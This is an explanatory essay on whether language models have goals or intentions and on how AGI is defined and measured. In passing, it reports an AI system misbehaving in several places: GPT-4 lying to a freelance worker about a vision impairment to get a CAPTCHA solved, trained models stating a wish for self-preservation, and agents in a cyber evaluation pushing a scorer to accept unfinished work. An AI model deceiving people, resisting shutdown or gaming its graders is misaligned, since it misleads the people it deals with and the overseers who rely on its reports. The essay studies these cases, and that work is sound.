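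They also claimed that a language model's text isn't based on any model of the world, a claim that researchers can test. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe a network that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, the researchers could determine from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Changing the activations for a square also changed the moves that the network predicted. So training on text alone can produce an internal model of what the text is about. An Othello board is an easier case than a bear, though, because the moves determine the board completely.

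Other replies question the standard itself. *Do Language Models Communicate?* calls this view of communication too restrictive. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) propose a pragmatic view of when to credit a model with understanding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that models can have something like communicative intentions in a limited sense. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. It formed a sub-goal of deceiving the worker and acted on it, but the testers had supplied the overall goal and prompted the model to write out its reasoning.

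The octopus argument is also limited to systems trained only to predict strings, which is how Bender and Koller define a language model. They say it doesn't apply to systems trained on data with further information about meaning. Human ratings and rewards for correct answers arguably provide such information, so the argument doesn't settle whether a fine-tuned chatbot or an agent with tools can have goals or intentions.

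### Playing a character

A model that only predicts text can still produce text about a character with goals. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as role-playing a character. This description lets people use words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them literally to the network.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. When a player asks a chatbot to think of an object, a model without hidden notes makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, rather than picking an object at the start. If the player gives up and asks for the object, then has the software generate that reply again, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. This couldn't happen if it had settled on an object at the beginning. They think the model likewise keeps a range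 of possible characters open for itself and narrows it as the conversation continues.

This picture draws on "Simulators", a September 2022 online essay by a writer called janus. *Janus' Simulators* explains that earlier thinkers had expected advanced AI to be an agent that pursues its own goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. "Simulators" argued that GPT was none of these. It compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern people without sharing their aims. The model can likewise produce a character with goals without having those goals itself.

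The role-play account explains the Bing conversation well. The training text is full of characters who want to survive, including the rogue computers of science fiction, and a suitable conversation can lead the model to play one. The account also explains why a chatbot's apparent goals can change quickly when the prompt changes.

But Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to models without fine-tuning, and say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the distinction between the network and its characters. If training makes a model play nearly the same character in every conversation, that character's goals will predict the system's behaviour as well as the system's own goals would. Shanahan and colleagues note that when a chatbot can send email or access a bank account, the difference between really acting for itself and only playing a character that does "starts to look a little moot".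 They also point out that the twenty-questions argument would not apply to a model that wrote the object down in a hidden monologue. Today's reasoning models could do this in their chain of thought.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives experimental support for the idea that networks represent characters with beliefs and aims. Andreas created an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed both, including any contradictions. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles that didn't indicate who had written them.

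The articles it generated contradicted one another, but most were consistent individually. Thirty-one per cent fitted the first type of author, 33 per cent the second, and 36 per cent only the third. A probe identified the type of author from the network's activations with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89 per cent of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but it had learned to infer an author's beliefs and write accordingly.

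In an earlier study that Andreas reviews, researchers found something similar with real text. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One of its neurons indicated with 92 per cent accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas sees this as a simple communicative intention, to praise or to criticise. He acknowledges that such results cover only a small part of what a person believes or wants. These networks are also far smaller and older than current chatbots.

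### Dennett's intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide when talk of a system's goals is more than a metaphor. You assume that the system is rational, work out what it should believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. If these predictions are reliable, the system has beliefs and desires in the sense that matters. For example, a person playing against a chess computer predicts its moves better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its code.

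This approach replaces a question about a machine's inner nature with one about its behaviour. The usual objection is that it is too broad, since it implies that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. One reply is that talk of wanting adds little for a thermostat, because we can predict its behaviour just as well by knowing that it turns on the heating below 20 degrees.

We can try to predict a chatbot's answers by assuming either that it aims to tell the truth or that it continues text in a likely way. Both assumptions predict that it will answer 42 when asked for 17 + 25, so a test needs questions for which their predictions differ. Andreas reports that Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote such questions in 2022 by choosing ones whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, only about 38 per cent of answers were truthful, and larger models did worse. The assumption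 that the models continue text in a likely way therefore predicted their answers better.

When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the share of truthful answers rose to 58 per cent. When the prompt was full of conspiracy theories, the share fell below 20 per cent. None of these prompts contained the answers, so the models had more true information than they normally used, and whether they used it depended on the character in the prompt.

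Goldstein and Levinstein require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They argue that LLMs meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. The model's internal states must carry information about the world, affect its output, support familiar kinds of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection such as training. The Othello network is one of their main examples.

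They are less sure about dispositions. A system has desires only if its behaviour is stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive, and leave the question open. The results with Professor Smith show why stability is hard to establish, since a few lines of text changed the goal the models seemed to pursue.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

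An intention, meaning a goal that a system has settled on and that guides its later steps, should be present before those steps. Lindsey and colleagues looked for one in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit".

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active inside the model at the break between the two lines. According to Anthropic, the researchers had expected the model to write word by word, without much forethought. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The planned word therefore influenced the words before it, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

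This is good evidence against the idea that a next-word predictor considers only the next word. It also limits what the twenty questions example shows, because a model can settle on something before writing it. But the plan covered only a single line, and the example was selected from the study's successes.

Planning of this kind doesn't conflict with training on prediction. In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers gave the example of a model that answers "An astronomer" when asked what to call a person who studies the stars. To choose "An" over "A", the model has to take into account that the next word will start with a vowel. Predicting the next word well can therefore require anticipating later words. Planning a rhyme does the same over a longer stretch of text. It is an intention only in a limited sense, since nothing suggests that the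 model cares how the poem turns out.

### How fully models pursue a given goal

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is the result it would get if it fully used its abilities. A value of 1 means full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

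In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height. One measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements is typically off by about 0.2 cm. A model with the goal of building the tallest tower would therefore measure each block repeatedly.

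Two blocks chosen at random from a set of four make a tower 15 cm tall on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. They beat random choice by 1.2 cm, when its measuring ability would allow 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measured badly but did its best could still score 1.

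To estimate R*, the team had each model find a block's height as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 choices by a builder that made errors of the same size. Other tasks included dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then building them, while the software replaced 20 per cent of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

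They ran eight models 30 times on each version of each task. Most models were not fully goal-directed, even when a task had no more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and fell so little short of fully using their abilities that the gap could be due to chance. Models often took too few measurements when finding the blocks' heights was only part of a larger task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only somewhat.

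Combining several tasks may be an ability of its own, in which case some of the shortfall comes from a lack of skill, not effort. But a second test, of persistence, broadly agreed with the main measure. The team asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, made the tower collapse at a set height and recorded whether the models tried again.

The goal in these experiments always came from the prompt, so the experiments show that models can pursue an assigned goal to different degrees, not that they have goals of their own. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out reasoning models because these often made up the results of their actions instead of waiting for them. The scores therefore apply only to ordinary chatbots from early 2025.

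### Consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for goals that nobody had assigned, by studying which outcomes models say they prefer across many scenarios. It asked whether a utility function could describe the choices, which means giving each outcome x a number U(x) such that the model prefers x to y whenever

U(x) > U(y)

No utility function can fit choices that go in a circle. If a model prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, U(tea) would have to be greater than itself. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. A model with few circles is therefore doing more than answering at random.

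The paper reports that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable, and concludes that LLMs develop value systems instead of merely parroting opinions. The increase in coherence is evidence against the simplest version of the parrot idea, because a system that repeated scattered opinions from the web should contradict itself often, as Andreas's network did from one article to the next.

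The main doubt is whether the preferences stay the same when the question is reworded. If a model prefers x to y in one phrasing and y to x in another, its choice depends on the wording and not on a stable aim. Models can be sensitive to wording even when there is one right answer, as Yuan and colleagues found with arithmetic. Even if the answers are consistent, the preferences could belong to a character that fine-tuning has taught the model to play.

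Stating a preference is also different from steering, since a model may say that it prefers an outcome but do nothing to bring it about when it has the chance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals may still behave helpfully because doing so serves those goals. It addresses this by studying a model's internal representations as well as its actions.

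### What rewards add

Pre-training penalises poor predictions, regardless of the text's effects in the world. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that led to success, sometimes over a long series of actions. Across many different problems, it favours behaviour that reaches the same kind of result by different routes, which fits the definition of a goal.

The argument gives a reason to expect agents trained in this way to pursue a goal, but it doesn't establish which one. Some evidence suggests that it may not be the one the developers intended. In a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, some forms of training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Shanahan and colleagues think such statements are no easier to take literally after this training than before it. A model that expresses a desire is portraying a goal, and its behaviour over a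 long task is better evidence of whether it has acquired one.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns such behaviour by OpenAI agents in a July 2026 cyber evaluation. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, the agents appeared to be trying to get the scorer to accept their answers, whether or not they had done the tasks as intended.

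The agents kept working toward the same result for days, which counts as goal-seeking in the modest sense of steering toward a state, even if they had no desires and the state came from their instructions. On another reading, this was misconfiguration and not purpose, because people had set up the evaluation badly and the agents only followed the path that its scoring and safeguards left open. A faulty set-up can explain why that path existed, but not why the agents persisted. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which was too little to trace the behaviour to its origins. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for investigations of the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produce them.

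### From "no goals" to "wrong sums"

A lack of goals can't explain errors in arithmetic. Pocket calculators have no goals and add correctly, while people who badly want the right total on a tax return still forget to carry a digit.

Bender and Koller connected intent and arithmetic more carefully. They gave GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, the words "Three plus five equals" and had it complete them five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that such a problem was beyond "any pure LM", because solving it requires interpreting the words in a world outside language, in this case arithmetic.

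But GPT-3, another pure predictor, was already reliable on two-digit addition that same year when given solved examples first. OpenAI's tests used numerals instead of words, but they still show that a pure predictor can add small numbers. Bender and Koller concede that a system could in principle learn what computer code does from text that includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, though they add that a developer would have to equip it to interpret them. A written sum such as 17 + 25 = 42 also pairs an input with its correct output, which may explain how GPT-3 learned to add. Arithmetic is unusual because text contains much of what there is to learn about it.

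The argument from goals to errors is stronger when it is about checking. A person who wants the right answer will check it and try again if something looks wrong. A system with an unreliable method and no tendency to check will leave its mistakes in place. A language model needs to check its answers because its method, unlike a calculator's, is not exact.

The benefit depends on how good the check is. Suppose each attempt is wrong with probability e, a check catches a wrong answer with probability d and never rejects a right one, and the system tries again after each rejection. An attempt then ends in one of three ways: a right answer with probability 1 − e, an undetected error with probability e(1 − d), or another attempt with probability ed. The chance that the final answer is wrong is

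P(wrong) = e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

If a fifth of a model's attempts are wrong and it tries again whenever a check catches an error, a check that catches half the errors reduces the final error rate to 11 per cent, and one that catches 90 per cent reduces it to 2.4 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent; trying again doesn't help a model that misreads the same digit every time.

Checking a sum can be much easier than doing it. An old method, casting out nines, compares remainders after division by 9, which anyone can find by adding up the digits. To check 17 + 25 = 42, the digits of 17 and 25 add up to 15, and 1 + 5 = 6. The digits of 42 also add up to 6, so the answer passes. Forgetting the carry gives 32, whose digits add up to 5, so that answer fails. A single missed carry always fails this test, because it changes the answer by a power of ten, and no power of ten is divisible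 by 9. About one in nine random errors would pass.

Reasoning models do some checking in their chains of thought, where they often repeat a calculation or try another method before giving an answer. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero began to go back over its earlier steps when trained with rewards for correct answers, although the company had not first fine-tuned it on examples of such reasoning. These rewards should encourage checking whenever it makes a correct answer more likely.

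But the checks are unreliable. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got long sums wrong in Mohsenvand's test with tokens to spare, so they must have either skipped a check or made one that missed the error. Even a simple check takes many steps on 1,000-digit numbers, and a model can make new mistakes along the way. The models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested often missed errors in sums they could do correctly. In the block-tower experiments, models that could measure carefully often stopped too soon when measuring was only one part of the task. A chatbot might likewise check a sum when that is the whole question but skip the check when the sum is one line of a budget.

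A developer can also add the check without giving the model a goal. Sun and colleagues used probes to choose which steps a model should redo. Ordinary software can run a calculation twice and compare the results, and adding such a routine to a calculator would not give it a goal.

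## Definitions of AGI and whether current models meet them

Language models became artificial general intelligence years ago by some definitions, but the models of late 2026 still fall short by others, often because they don't keep learning after training. Arithmetic errors make little difference under any of the main definitions, because most of them compare a model with people, who also get long sums wrong.

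*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can work in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently suggested it in 2001 for the title of a book by Goertzel. The book's definition required some self-understanding, autonomous self-control and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created. Later definitions often leave out one or more of these requirements, which is a large part of why they lead to different conclusions about today's models.

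### Success in many environments, or speed of learning

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for people, animals and machines alike. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and give an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins in each round and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. An agent is right half the time if it always guesses one head, and a quarter of the time if it always guesses two.

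K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits has 1/1,024 the weight of one that needs 10. Under this definition, an agent's intelligence is its total success over every environment a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting most.

Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that the measure is purely theoretical and can't directly evaluate real agents. No general method can find the shortest program for every environment. The formula also has no threshold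 above which a system counts as an AGI, so it can't settle whether any current model is one. It does separate intelligence from having goals of one's own, because the rewards come from the environment.

François Chollet objects to measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that even human intelligence is specialised. People solve navigation puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. They are good at finding a short route through a few points, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree, and that researchers should compare AI with people on the range of tasks that people can do.

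Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that this definition covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of it.

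By this standard, how a language model rates depends on what counts as practice. Someone who hears or reads 50,000 words a day takes in about 365 million words in 20 years. Olmo 3's pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as many. If all of that counts as practice, the model learns very inefficiently. If pre-training instead counts as starting knowledge, and only the examples in a prompt are practice, the model can look efficient. But Chollet would not accept that comparison, because the model would start with far more knowledge than a person is born with.

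### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company's agreement with Microsoft used the same definition, and its "AGI clause" could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies removed the clause in April 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, however far the technology advances.

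Another definition of AGI, from leaked documents mentioned in Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*, is a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects this approach because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. A profit threshold is easy to check, but it measures commercial success more than intelligence.

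The charter's definition doesn't specify which work counts. If nursing, building and cooking are included, a chatbot can't meet it without a capable robot body. If only work at a computer counts, whether a model meets it depends on how well agents do real jobs without supervision. In one respect the standard is above human level, since no individual outperforms other people at most kinds of work.

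### Breadth and performance

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, grades a system on breadth, the range of tasks it can do, and performance, how well it does them compared with people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a general system as "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which only plays Go, is a narrow system at the "Virtuoso" level.

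Morris and colleagues rated the systems of about 2024 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI, for systems about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A leading model of 2026 is at least that good. It is harder to say whether it reaches the next level, "Competent", partly because the comparison is with skilled adults. In translation, for example, a model has to match the minority of people who can translate.

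*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the framework as based on what a system can do, not how it does it, so a model that matched patterns could still qualify. The framework also requires general systems to learn new skills, which is harder for a model with fixed parameters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise it for dividing systems into just "narrow" and "general", and propose five levels of generality instead. Their objection is reasonable, because a chatbot that writes, programs and translates but can't remember last week's conversations doesn't fit well into either category.

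### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this using Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of research on test results. They test ten of these abilities, each worth 10 points, by adapting tests designed for people. A system has to score 100 to count as an AGI.

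| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. The tasks include recalling what someone said yesterday, remembering a grocery list and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. In early 2023, Peter Harrison would not call ChatGPT an AGI because it failed to learn from its conversations. Both models also scored zero on avoiding made-up facts, so their memory retrieval scores come entirely from fluency in producing words and ideas.

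GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably score higher. But any model that still got zero for memory storage could score at most 90. It might earn some of the missing points by saving notes between conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long prompts and web searches as "capability contortions" that use one strength to hide a weakness in memory, so they would probably be wary of such notes too.

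*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that people still have to choose how to weight the abilities and what kind of memory to allow. The definition also doesn't specify whether a system can qualify if it acts only when prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities because a high total could hide a serious weakness.

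### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because LLMs could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a system's generality is separate from its intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general although they could barely write. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader set of abilities. He accepts that people can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics, but says that LLMs don't separate language from reasoning in the same way.

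This is a good argument that LLMs are general in the sense that they can attempt almost anything, but it doesn't show that they do it well. GPT-3 would attempt any sum, yet it got most five-digit ones wrong. On the scale in "Levels of AGI", such a system could be general only at the lowest level.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger claim in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and ask what we require of individual people. Nobody knows everything or is good at every task, so an AGI does not have to be perfect or universal. It also doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass human intelligence. Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence,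 current LLMs do too."

The comment sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues say current LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

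They also answer common objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes several of the replies:

- **Models have no model of the world.** Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
- **Models don't act on their own.** The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent.
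- **Models have no body.** We would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.
- **Models make things up.** People have false memories and often state them confidently.
- **Models need too much data.** A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

The last reply contradicts Chollet's definition, by which the player who needed only a year showed more intelligence, if both started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard. Chen and colleagues are asking what a system can do now, while Chollet is asking how well it would learn something new, so neither side is making a factual mistake.

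### Replies to the comment

Readers of Daily Nous, several of them philosophers, found weaknesses in these arguments. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines AGI by what humans can do, then dismisses the requirement of a body as bias towards humans. Some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement, so a system without a body would fail at least those. This inconsistency is limited, because the definition requires a system to do almost all human tasks, not every one.

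Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. A big enough lookup table could in principle hold a suitable reply to every possible message, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He thinks we attribute intelligence to other people partly because we know they produce their answers much as we do, a reason that doesn't apply to computers.

The lookup table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't describe current models well. The models that researchers have looked inside calculate short sums, if imperfectly, instead of finding stored answers. That doesn't fully answer Maudlin, who would also want to know whether the process is similar enough to human thought. Knowing that engineers built LLMs to predict tokens tells us little about how a trained network arrives at its answers, though some critics say it means we already know how LLMs work.

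Will Conner defended the requirement of autonomy. He suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to apply knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. The Oracle of Delphi shows at most that something can be intelligent without these abilities, not that it can be *generally* intelligent without them. Conner also thought the comment treated embodiment too quickly, since the real concern may be whether a system can learn from its surroundings' feedback.

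Another commenter, discussing made-up facts, pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of their answers are less reliable, while an LLM's errors are hard to predict. Chen and colleagues are right that people also make confident mistakes, but users can work around a weakness more easily when they know where it is.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, concludes that the answer to the comment's question may be yes in one sense and no in another. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) reject comparing AI with individual people, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. This fairly describes how people build bridges or write encyclopedias, but if AGI had to match the abilities of a whole society, no individual person would have general intelligence.

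Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about LLMs, proposed a different standard in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes his definition, which requires flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". By this standard, a system that wins olympiad medals but unpredictably fails at easy tasks is not an AGI. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with many others.

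### Average people, experts and bad days

Much of the disagreement is about which people to compare a model with. One definition listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* requires an AI to outperform the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill. Chen and colleagues require only what we expect of an individual person. A model could easily meet the second definition but not the first.

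Even "average" can be a high standard if it applies to every ability. Burnell and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose testing AI systems on ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. If the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them, since (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be larger, but most people would still fail. Most people would also fall short of a perfect score as defined by Hendrycks and colleagues, who acknowledge that it requires mastery of every area and more than a college degree.

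The opposite problem is that an average can hide a complete failure. A system that scores 8 out of 10 on each of ten abilities gets 80 points in total, and so does one that scores 10 on eight of them and zero on the other two. If the result were the lowest score instead, the first system would get 8 and the second would get zero. GPT-5 would also get zero, because that is its score for memory storage. Burnell and colleagues say a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties would probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can.

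However, people can also lack an ability completely. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compared LLMs to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory loss, and argued that such deficits don't mean a person lacks general intelligence. This is a good objection to requiring any one ability. But a patient who can't form new memories would struggle in most jobs, so memory still matters for definitions based on work.

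Performance can also vary from one attempt to the next. A system that gets a task right 95 per cent of the time has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting it right ten times in a row. Most tests report the 95 per cent, but an employer who can't check every result may care more about the 60 per cent. Marcus's reliability requirement concerns this kind of failure, and a high average score isn't enough to show that a system meets it.

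### Tools, autonomy, learning and a body

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because the parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge that the same model would then seem more intelligent with better software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. If a model can search the web, a history quiz no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve this problem.

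Hendrycks and colleagues are more interested in what a system can do without such workarounds. Each approach suits a different question. Someone deciding whether to use an AI agent for their accounts needs to know what the whole system can do, while a researcher who wants to know whether the network has learned to reason or remember should test it with the tools switched off.

The early definition in Goertzel's book required autonomy, and OpenAI's charter still does. The Levels of AGI framework grades autonomy separately, and Chen and colleagues don't require it. Autonomy greatly affects how dangerous or useful a system is, but a system could conceivably solve any problem and still act only when asked. Autonomy is therefore a better requirement for a definition about replacing workers than for one about intelligence.

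Continued learning has a stronger claim to be part of the definition of AGI. It was in the early definition, it is close to the centre of Chollet's, and its absence is the main reason GPT-5 could not have reached 100 points. Burnell and colleagues also say that an adaptable system should learn and retain new skills over time, while many current systems learn only during training or from the text they are given. A new employee who had to reread the same instructions every morning would lack an ability that most people have, even if they did the work well by the afternoon.

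Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better. This standard is stricter than most definitions, because a system that needed as much experience as a person would fail. Goertzel has a different doubt about GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted OpenAI's claim. He told Musser that it helps him work faster but lacks a creative spark and doesn't do anything he couldn't do himself, though many people would fail that test too.

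Few definitions require a body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch to measure the mind separately from its "actuators or sensors". Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or a robot among the ways a system can produce output, but say a system may not need every human sense. Only OpenAI's definition makes physical ability clearly important, provided that "most economically valuable work" includes physical work.

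### Whether wrong sums disqualify a model

Most people can't work out 48,317 × 29,654 in their heads, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Chollet gives multiplying ten-digit numbers as an example of a task that human minds are not suited to, because it requires a large working memory. A model that can't calculate such a product in a single forward pass therefore fails a test that nearly all people would also fail.

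A fair comparison gives people and models the same conditions. A forward pass is more like a snap answer than like mental arithmetic, since a person working in their head can take many steps over several minutes. A model's chain of thought is closer to working on paper. With chain of thought, the three leading models in Mohsenvand's test made no mistakes even when multiplying two 20-digit numbers, while most people would probably make mistakes doing this on paper. With a calculator, both people and models usually get the right answer if they enter the right numbers.

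A few highly trained people can multiply five-digit numbers in their heads. This matters only if the standard for AGI compares a model with the best humans. Even by that standard, the leading models would fail on products of this size only if they were not allowed to write out the steps.

Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring gives little weight to long calculations. Arithmetic is worth 2 of the 100 points, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks. In one sample question, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones, then buys 6 bags of 9 blue pens and 2 bags of 6 red ones, which makes 22 + 10 + 54 + 12 = 98 pens. Speed at simple arithmetic, such as 9 × 10 × 11, is worth one more point, which both models also got. GPT-4 earned these points although it got only 4 per cent of four-digit products right in another study.

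Good arithmetic is equally weak evidence in favour of AGI. Chen and colleagues say that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman skill at arithmetic. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that numerical tasks from human intelligence tests are trivial for machines and so reveal little about machine intelligence. Such tasks have proved difficult for language models, but the point still holds for a model that can call a calculator.

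By Chollet's definition, GPT-4's failure at long multiplication matters less than its failure when an unfamiliar formula replaced the one for converting temperatures. The second failure matters more because GPT-4 had to apply known operations to something new, and it got none of the problems right. o1-preview's success with the unfamiliar formula counts in its favour for the same reason.

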